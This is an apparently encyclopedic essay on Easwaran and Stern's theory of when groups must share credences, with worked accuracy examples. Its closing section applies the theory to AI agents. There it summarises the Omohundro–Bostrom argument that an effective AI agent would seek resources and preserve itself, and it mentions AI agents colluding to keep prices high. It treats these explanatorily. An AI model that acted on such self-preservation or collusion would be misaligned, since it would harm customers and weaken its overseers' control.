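In the car park, the couple may disagree about the weather because nothing they are trying to do there depends on it. Inside the shop, they are buying dinner for that evening. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys meat to roast, they have wasted money and may end up with a dinner of strawberries, cheese and roast meat. They could have talked first and perhaps bought pasta, which suits any weather.

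One might object that the couple need to agree only on a menu. Rowbottom proposes treating a group's credences as agreed betting terms, which need not match any member's private opinion. Easwaran and Stern answer that people who make plans together often don't know what choices each will face later, so they need to settle in advance how much possible gain would justify a given risk, which is what a credence does. Easwaran and Stern are willing to call these "institutional credences", though they doubt that these differ much from private ones. This is a good answer for a political party or a long research project, but a weaker one for a single dinner, where agreeing on the menu would be enough.

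### Agreement and accuracy

Some philosophers argue that credences should be as close to the truth as possible, and prefer this approach to a theory of belief based on betting. A common measure of error is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same claim.

| Credences | Total error if true | Total error if false |
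|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

They can be sure of a lower total if they both move to 0.5, even though they have no idea whether the claim is true. The same holds for any two different credences. Write them as *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*, where *m* is their average, and let *v* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

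(*m* + *d* − *v*)² + (*m* − *d* − *v*)² = 2(*m* − *v*)² + 2*d*².

If both people adopt *m*, the last term disappears, so the total falls by 2*d*² whatever the truth is. For Christensen and his wife, it would fall by about 0.03.

In the example, any shared credence between about 0.49 and 0.51, not just the average, has a lower total error than 0.4 and 0.6 in both cases. Sarah Moss has argued that people who measure accuracy in the same way should choose the average, because it has the best expected total when their expectations are averaged. Easwaran and Stern do not require any particular compromise, so the two people can still bargain over which one to choose. The person at 0.6 expects a total error of 0.52 if nobody moves, 0.50 if they meet in the middle, and 0.48 if the other person comes all the way to 0.6. The person at 0.4 would rather they both settled on 0.4. If only one of them has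 read the weather forecast, the middle is probably the wrong place to meet.

It also assumes that they care about their total accuracy. If the claim is true and both move to 0.5, the person who started at 0.6 becomes less accurate, with an error of 0.25 instead of 0.16. Why should that person accept the loss for the sake of someone else's credence? Moral philosophers raise a similar objection to adding up welfare. They appeal to the *separateness of persons*, the idea that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a loss.

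Easwaran and Stern reply that a single person's coherence requires trade-offs too. The man with the rover bets would do better to swap his credences, to 60 per cent for the launch and 40 per cent for the landing. His total error would stay the same if the rover landed or never launched, and would fall if it launched and crashed. But if it landed, the swap would have made his credence in the landing less accurate and his credence in the launch more accurate. Selim Berker pointed out such trade-offs and rejects all accuracy arguments because of them. Easwaran and Stern accept trade-offs between claims within one person's project, and between people within one group's project.

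That reply is effective against anyone who already accepts accuracy arguments for individuals, especially those who accept R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew's argument for conditionalization, which adds up accuracy across a person's time slices. They would need to explain why the sum matters for time slices and not for colleagues. But the reply does not show that many groups care about this sum. A research team wants to publish the right answer, and may not mind how wrong one of its members was before then.

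### Irrationality and tragedy

Easwaran and Stern test their two conditions on a series of cases. In one, Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul has a credence of 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and Mitch has a credence of 1/3. Paul does something that will gain the party one point in the polls if the market rises and cost it two if the market falls. Mitch does something that will gain the party one point if the market falls and cost it two if the market rises. Each man's gamble is fair by his own credence, but together they cost the party a point whatever happens. Paul and Mitch want the same thing and could easily have talked, so they are collectively irrational.

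Nancy belongs to the other party. If her actions and Paul's together damage his party, they are not irrational as a pair, because she never wanted his party to do well. Sheldon is a billionaire who runs a political action committee and wants what Paul wants, but the law forbids them to coordinate strategy. If they accidentally work against each other, that is bad luck for the party and doesn't show that they are irrational.

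The authors also give scientific cases. Rosalind, James and Francis work down the hall from one another on the structure of a molecule. Rosalind's photographs suggest an even number of strands, while James and Francis's theory has three. If they share the project, they ought to reach some compromise. Edward and Othniel are rival fossil hunters. One is 80 per cent confident that a skull belongs on the short end of a skeleton, and the other is equally confident that it belongs on the long end. Their total error would be lower if each gave both ends 50 per cent, but neither cares about the other's accuracy, so each can reasonably back his own view.

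In one case, set in 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad are both interested in Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether equations of a certain kind have whole-number solutions. Julia is confident that no such method exists if the Fibonacci numbers have a property called being *diophantine*. Yuri is confident that they have this property. Neither is confident about whether the method exists. If each were 90 per cent confident, anyone who combined their two beliefs would have to be at least 80 per cent confident that there is no method. But the Cold War prevents them from communicating. Easwaran and Stern call this a tragedy rather than irrationality, though they add that the politics that kept the two apart may have been irrational.

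As in Easwaran's work on cities, the answer depends on what people could have done. Paul and Sheldon cannot lawfully talk, but they may be able to campaign to change the law. Easwaran and Stern notice this difficulty when they discuss individuals.

### One person over time

A person's time slices usually meet both conditions. People tend to treat their lives as one project, and memory and intention connect their earlier and later selves. But there are exceptions. Saul's values change greatly on the road to Damascus, and afterwards he may see his earlier self as a rival, with no reason to keep their beliefs in line. A lawyer may argue at different times that two different people fired the same fatal shot. And the time slices of someone with a serious memory disorder can be like Julia and Yuri, who want the same thing but cannot pass on what they know.

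On this account, conditionalization applies only to people whose values and memory are stable enough, which is true of most people most of the time.

The meaning of "could" matters when someone drinks too much and can't remember the next day what they learned the night before. If "could" refers to what the morning self was able to do, that self was under no pressure to agree with the evening self, because it could have done nothing. If it refers to what the whole series of time slices was able to do, the series did fail, because the evening self could have stopped drinking. Easwaran and Stern say that both readings give legitimate notions of rationality. They also think that forgetful people may have good reason to take notes, and that groups should often give some members the job of keeping the others informed. On the second reading, a group that could have set up such a system and didn't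 would be hard to excuse, even if its members could do little at the time.

### Degrees of unity and divided loyalties

Both conditions come in degrees. Easwaran and Stern lived on different continents while they wrote, and they suggest that the demand to agree was stronger when they were talking online than when they couldn't reach each other. Chemists who study a molecule together need to agree about the molecule but not about religion. Easwaran and Stern use *degree of unity* for the extent to which a collection shares goals and can coordinate. They distinguish it from the degree of incoherence, which other philosophers have measured by the size of the sure loss or by the distance from coherent credences. For a couple with different credences in one claim, the sure loss is the difference between the credences times the total stake. Christensen and his wife have credences that differ by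 a quarter, so they lose $1 on a total stake of $4. If their credences were 10 and 90 per cent, they would lose $3.20. How irrational a collection is depends on both its unity and its incoherence, but Easwaran and Stern offer no formula for measuring unity or for combining the two.

Without a formula, it is hard to advise anyone who belongs to several groups. Easwaran and Stern give the example of Angela, a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of her party. Her church, laboratory and party disagree about various things. She can keep the same credences all week and fit none of the groups perfectly, or she can change them to suit each group and disagree with herself.

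Here is one way the choice can work out, using invented numbers. Suppose, leaving the party aside, that her church has a credence of 0.2 in some claim and her laboratory has 0.8, and that she learns nothing relevant between Sunday and Monday. We can measure each disagreement by how much averaging the two credences would reduce error.

| Angela's credences | With church | With laboratory | With herself | Total |
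|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on both days | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, then 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If all three relationships count equally, Angela does best by wavering a little. This supports Easwaran and Stern's suggestion that flip-flopping can sometimes be justified. But the result depends on the equal weights, and Easwaran and Stern do not say how to set them. They ask whether it matters how much time she spends with each group, how much she cares about it or how much power it has over her, but they do not answer. They also leave open whether any single standard covers both what is best for Angela and what is best for her groups.

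The groups need not agree with each other, since they may have no shared goals and no way to coordinate. Angela can share one interest with her church and another with her laboratory even if the church and the laboratory have nothing in common.

Easwaran and Stern apply this to a Miami politician who approves a community centre by the ocean and also campaigns for flood insurance. The centre makes sense only if the beachfront will be safe for decades, but the politician argues for the insurance on the grounds that the sea is rising. The two projects involve different colleagues and may both do some good, so the contradiction may be only slightly self-defeating. Easwaran and Stern think that people in this position may still owe others some honesty. If asked, the politician should say that a belief is only a working supposition. They treat supposition as a short-lived belief, on a scale with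 stable conviction at the other end.

### Judging only the moment

Moss shares Hedden's time-slice view, on which only a person's momentary self is fundamentally rational or irrational. Like Easwaran and Stern, Hedden and Moss deny that being the same person in itself creates a duty to agree with one's past self, and they compare a person's other time slices to other people. But Hedden and Moss conclude that there are no basic requirements on a whole life or a group, whereas Easwaran and Stern conclude that there can be requirements on both.

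A defender of the time-slice view can explain much of what goes wrong in the shop. Each spouse has good reason to ask what the other is buying, and one who doesn't bother is irrational at that moment. The two views can differ when neither spouse is individually at fault. Suppose a reliable person has mistakenly told each spouse that the other is buying only drinks. On the time-slice view, nobody has been irrational. Easwaran and Stern could still say that the couple were irrational, since they shared a goal and could have talked, or they could say that the false information had made coordination impossible. Their conditions are compatible with either answer, but the second would bring their view much closer to the time-slice view.

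Some arguments for conditionalization also fit the time-slice view. Easwaran's 2013 argument shows that a person should now *plan* to conditionalize, but not that the later self must carry out the plan. Easwaran and Stern therefore call such norms "pseudo-diachronic."

Their best point against the time-slice view comes from David Lewis, who described believing that a town's main street ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used his beliefs about streets to get around town and his beliefs about trains to reach distant cities, so the inconsistency did no harm. If coherence matters only where beliefs serve a common project, it may not be required even at a single moment. Hedden and Moss would then need some further reason to give the time slice special status.

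### The value of disagreement

Many philosophers of science think groups often do better when their members disagree. In Kevin Zollman's models, as PhilArchive summarises them, scientists keep working on different approaches if they share limited information or start with extreme beliefs. This creates a difficulty for Easwaran and Stern. Suppose two doctors each test the treatment they think is better. If their credences that treatment A is better are 0.4 and 0.6, they will test both treatments. If both move to 0.505, their total error is lower today, but they will both test A and may never find out that B is better. The accuracy argument is based only on their current errors, not on what they might learn later.

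Easwaran and Stern admit that they don't know how to compare the two kinds of argument. Their account leaves room for some diversity, since people who belong to different groups will be pulled toward different opinions. They also suggest that a group can get diversity through supposition, with one doctor temporarily supposing that B is better and acting on it. But they hold that supposition is itself a kind of belief, so the two doctors do disagree while one of them is supposing this. A simpler solution is for the doctors to share a credence of 0.505 and agree that one of them will test B. That works when they can trust each other to do the less promising job. If credit goes to whoever backs the winning treatment, B may not get tested unless the doctors really disagree.

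## What the account implies for artificial agents

Easwaran's two conditions, sharing a goal and being able to coordinate, do not require a human body, so they might also apply to groups of AI systems. Easwaran's papers on groups do not apply them to such systems, although the one on cities borrows an argument from writers on AI.

### Easwaran's remarks on AI

In the 2017 Reddit session, a reader asked Easwaran about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Easwaran had accepted invitations to talk with MIRI's researchers and had enjoyed a conference on self-prediction that MIRI held with philosophers at Cambridge. Easwaran thought MIRI's ideas about Newcomb-style problems were among the most interesting new ways they had seen in quite a while to justify some intuitions. They also praised MIRI's work on logical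 induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but thought it did not yet solve the decision theory problem that had motivated it.

Easwaran was less convinced than MIRI's researchers that the AI risks they discussed were important. Easwaran mentioned a long Facebook discussion comparing AI risk with the risks of other complex intelligent systems, such as those some people see in neoliberal market capitalism, but did not say what they had concluded from it. The comparison fits Easwaran's later work, since a market probably meets their weak conditions for being an agent. It could serve desires that its members share while doing damage that none of them intended.

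That answer is nine years old. In July 2026 Easwaran commented on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post about Eric Schwitzgebel's view that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. Easwaran had found AI-written code very useful for side projects and class activities. They said that AI systems have both powerful abilities and major incapacities, often on tasks that people consider similar, and that it is a "rookie mistake" to assume that a system that fails at one task must do worse at everything harder. They had also heard that AI might use up mathematicians' stock of conjectures without adding many new ideas, but they didn't know whether this was true or would still be true in a few months. These comments address AI's abilities, not its dangers, so it would be wrong to present the 2017 answer as Easwaran's current view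 of AI risk.

### Does a city want to survive?

Easwaran applies an argument by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom to cities. Omohundro asked what a superintelligent AI would want, whatever its final goals were. As Easwaran presents the answer, any agent in our universe needs space, time, energy and matter. An agent that pursues its goals well will try to avoid losing these resources, use them efficiently, acquire more and find new uses for them. It will also try to preserve and improve itself. Easwaran adds information to the list. Omohundro does not explicitly call it a resource, but much of his paper is about how AI systems would acquire and protect it.

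Citing Bostrom, Easwaran says that an effective agent will put some value on its own continued existence, or at least on that of an exact duplicate. The agent need not value survival for its own sake, but it usually has some project that it can advance better than anyone else can. There are exceptions, such as a parent who dies to save a child. This argument tempers Hume's view that an agent may want anything at all.

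Easwaran extends the argument to cities. If a city is an agent whose desires are the ones its residents share, it will have some desire to protect itself so it can keep serving them. Easwaran expects this desire to show up in the residents, who usually care whether the city works well and whether its economy and public finances are healthy.

The argument is weaker for a city than for a person. On Easwaran's definition, a city has a desire only if its residents share it, so it is not enough that the city's survival would be useful to them. Easwaran partly deals with this by pointing out that people often don't realise they care about local businesses or good transport until these fail. But a desire such as "that I can easily get clean water" is not about any particular city. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir, and offers everyone in the town there an equally good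 home and job elsewhere, with the same neighbours. If they are all happy to go, the best way to serve the town's shared desires is to end the town, and the town has no separate desire to survive.

Residents may also prefer a city that stays small. So a city wants to survive and grow only to the extent that its residents need that city in particular. Most residents do need their own city, because moving is expensive and not all of their friends would come with them. A group of AI agents would likewise want to preserve itself only if its members' goals depended on the group. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Omohundro's argument would still apply to each member.

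### Many copies of one model

The conclusions below extend Easwaran's two conditions to groups of AI agents and are not Easwaran's own. They treat an AI agent's assigned task as its desire, which is a generous use of the word, though Easwaran does not particularly distinguish desires from goals. Anyone who thinks AI systems have no desires can instead treat them as tools and ask how well they serve their users.

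The simplest case is many copies of one model working on the same task. Easwaran recommended something like this in the Daily Nous discussion, after another commenter complained that Claude had invented line numbers for a couplet in a 700-page poem. Easwaran replied that language models are particularly bad at finding exact locations and that an ordinary text search does this well. For a task that requires interpretation, such as finding metaphors about birds, they suggested a script that splits the text into paragraphs, calls a model separately on each one and gathers the results. They thought such a script was extremely unlikely to miss any examples.

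The separate calls serve the same goal, and the script coordinates them. This works for finding birds because the model can judge each paragraph alone. It would not work for finding contradictions. If a character dies on page 30 and reappears on page 600, no call includes both passages, and the calls are in the same position as Julia and Yuri, the mathematicians whom the Cold War kept apart. The calls could not have done better, so their failure is a tragedy. But the programmer could have added a step to compare the calls' results, so if the programmer is part of the group, the group was irrational.

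Splitting up a task can also make the results less consistent. Matthew Braham said in the same discussion that he had used Claude to grade short answers from an ethics exam. In working notes that Braham posted, Claude recommended against dividing the scripts among several subagents, because this would bring back the variation between graders that his comparison was meant to measure. In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems in animal groups. Communication takes time and energy, signals can carry only limited information, and a group can lose efficiency by dividing a task and recombining the results. They treat these problems separately from conflicts of motive, which copies that share a single goal would largely avoid.

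Copies may also share each other's mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues give the standard explanation of why a crowd can be more accurate than its members. If *n* individuals make independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is only σ²/*n*. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average is

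σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 100 copies of an agent each make an estimate with variance σ², and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure), the variance of their average is about 0.41σ². Averaging just three independent estimates with the same individual variance would do better, at about 0.33σ². Easwaran and Stern's argument for compromise doesn't help here, because copies that already have the same credence gain nothing by compromising, however wrong that credence is.

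One remedy is to give agents different jobs. Eric Steinhart, another commenter, was most interested in systems that pair generators, which propose ideas, with verifiers, which check them. He said that one such system had found a flaw in a hypothesis about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. A generator and a verifier can belong to one collective agent even though the verifier looks for mistakes in the generator's work. Easwaran quotes similar conditions from Donald Gillies for a group to need shared probabilities. Gillies says the members must have a common purpose, though it does not matter much whether this leads to solidarity or rivalry. Information must also flow between them, either through a central point or from one member to another.

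### Agents with different owners

Agents that act for different people share fewer goals. A buyer's agent wants a low price and a seller's agent wants a high one, but both want the payment system to work. They could be collectively irrational if they overload the payment system, but not just because they fail to agree on a price.

Language-model agents have often handled shared interests badly. *Research Line*, the research group EuroSafe AI's list of its projects, describes a 2024 paper called *Cooperate or Collapse*. The paper simulates a village in which agents share a finite resource. Each month they act, talk to one another and reflect. Most of the models failed to use the resource sustainably, with survival rates below 54 per cent. Since the villagers all needed the resource and could talk, this looks like irrationality rather than tragedy. But talking may not be enough if nobody can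 hold the others to their promises. The models also date from 2024, and today's are much more capable.

Pepijn Cobben and colleagues tried mediation, contracts and structured communication, and recovered 14 to 18 per cent of the lost welfare. If a group could have achieved a total benefit of 100 but achieved only 60, recovering that share of the missing 40 would bring it to about 66 or 67, so most of the loss would remain. The remaining loss is tragic if the agents still had no reliable way to coordinate, but irrational if they had one and failed to use it.

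In his talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Vincent Conitzer calls failures of this kind "tragedies of algorithmic interaction". In Easwaran's terms, the avoidable ones would often be irrational. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University studies such failures, and he is especially interested in how the differences between AI systems and people might help prevent them. For example, programs can sometimes read each other's code. In an invented example, two companies' agents share a server, and each can use it lightly or heavily. The table gives the benefit to company A, then to company B.

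| | B uses it lightly | B uses it heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A uses it lightly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A uses it heavily | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better with heavy use whatever the other does, so both use the server heavily and get 2 each. Suppose instead that both install a program that reads the other program's code and uses the server lightly if that code is identical to its own, and heavily otherwise. Each company then gets 3. A company that installed anything else would get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. The companies still have separate interests, but their agents can coordinate in a way that people usually can't. This works only if each company knows which program the other is really running, and a language model is much harder to read than a few lines of code.

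Better coordination can also hurt outsiders. If the agents of rival shops learn to keep prices high together, the shops succeed as a group at their customers' expense. But a larger group that includes the customers would be doing badly at letting people buy what they need. Easwaran's account allows both judgments but gives no rule for deciding which group matters more.

### People and AI systems in one firm

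When a firm uses AI systems, it is unclear whether those systems are members of the firm. Easwaran counts pipes, buildings and laws as part of a city only to the extent that they shape, and are shaped by, people's activities. AI systems could be part of a firm in the same way, in which case the firm is rational to the extent that it serves the desires its people share. They could also be members with goals of their own. Both descriptions may fit the same events, just as one rubbish collection can be attributed to the resident, the official or the driver.

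Whether a firm's AI agents count as members or as infrastructure can affect whether the firm counts as rational. Imagine a firm with 20 employees and 1,000 AI agents. All of them aim to finish a project by Friday, but only the employees want to be home by six. If the agents count as members, they could determine which desires are common. The employees would then be the unusual ones, and Easwaran suggests that such people might be only partial members. A manager could therefore make the firm look more rational just by adding copies of the agents. It seems better to treat the agents as infrastructure unless we have an independent reason to think their goals matter.

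Even if only people count, the firm needs to know what they want. In the Daily Nous discussion, Easwaran recalled talking to someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen solved open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, and many of the correct ones were too badly written. This is impressive if the goal is to solve open problems, but to help mathematicians understand something new, the group might do better to generate fewer papers and spend more effort rewriting the good ones.

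People and AI systems that work together also need compatible probabilities. In 2017 Easwaran thought that explicit calculations with agreed probabilities and values might often help businesses decide what to do, but warned that when an event is extremely unlikely and the stakes are extremely high, small disagreements about the procedure can lead to very different actions. Suppose a data leak would cost a firm $100 million, and a $50,000 safeguard would certainly prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of a leak is above 0.05 per cent. If the security staff put the chance at 0.1 per cent and an AI purchasing agent puts it at 0.01 per cent, the staff may design a system around a safeguard that the agent then refuses to buy. Because the staff and the agent share a goal and could easily have compared their estimates, this would be irrational under Easwaran and Stern's conditions.

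### Goals, blame and experience

A group can be rational in Easwaran's sense and still be dangerous, since a thousand agents that run a fraud efficiently are good at achieving their goal. Success at one task also doesn't show that a group will succeed at the next. Easwaran says the account is meant to evaluate how well individuals and communities live up to their own goals, not to explain or predict what they do. It applies to particular behaviours and habits, so it does not require rationality to be a lasting trait of the agent.

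On this account, judging the group also leaves open who is to blame, as with the blocked escalators. If the paragraph-by-paragraph script misses a contradiction, the programmer, the model's developer and the person who relied on the result may all have contributed.

In the 2017 session, Easwaran said that all value comes from the goals of things with desires or purposes. They hoped to derive a kind of utilitarianism based on satisfying desires, but admitted that some steps were missing. On this view, the goals of a team of AI agents would add no moral weight to those of its members, because a group's desires, in Easwaran's weak sense, are just the ones its members share. If 20 people want clean water, counting the group's desire as a twenty-first would count the same desires twice. It is also unclear whether the members' goals carry any moral weight, because a task that someone has assigned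 to an AI agent may not be the kind of desire that matters morally.

Being an agent is also different from having experiences. A team of AI agents could meet the conditions for a collective agent without feeling anything, because those conditions do not include feeling.
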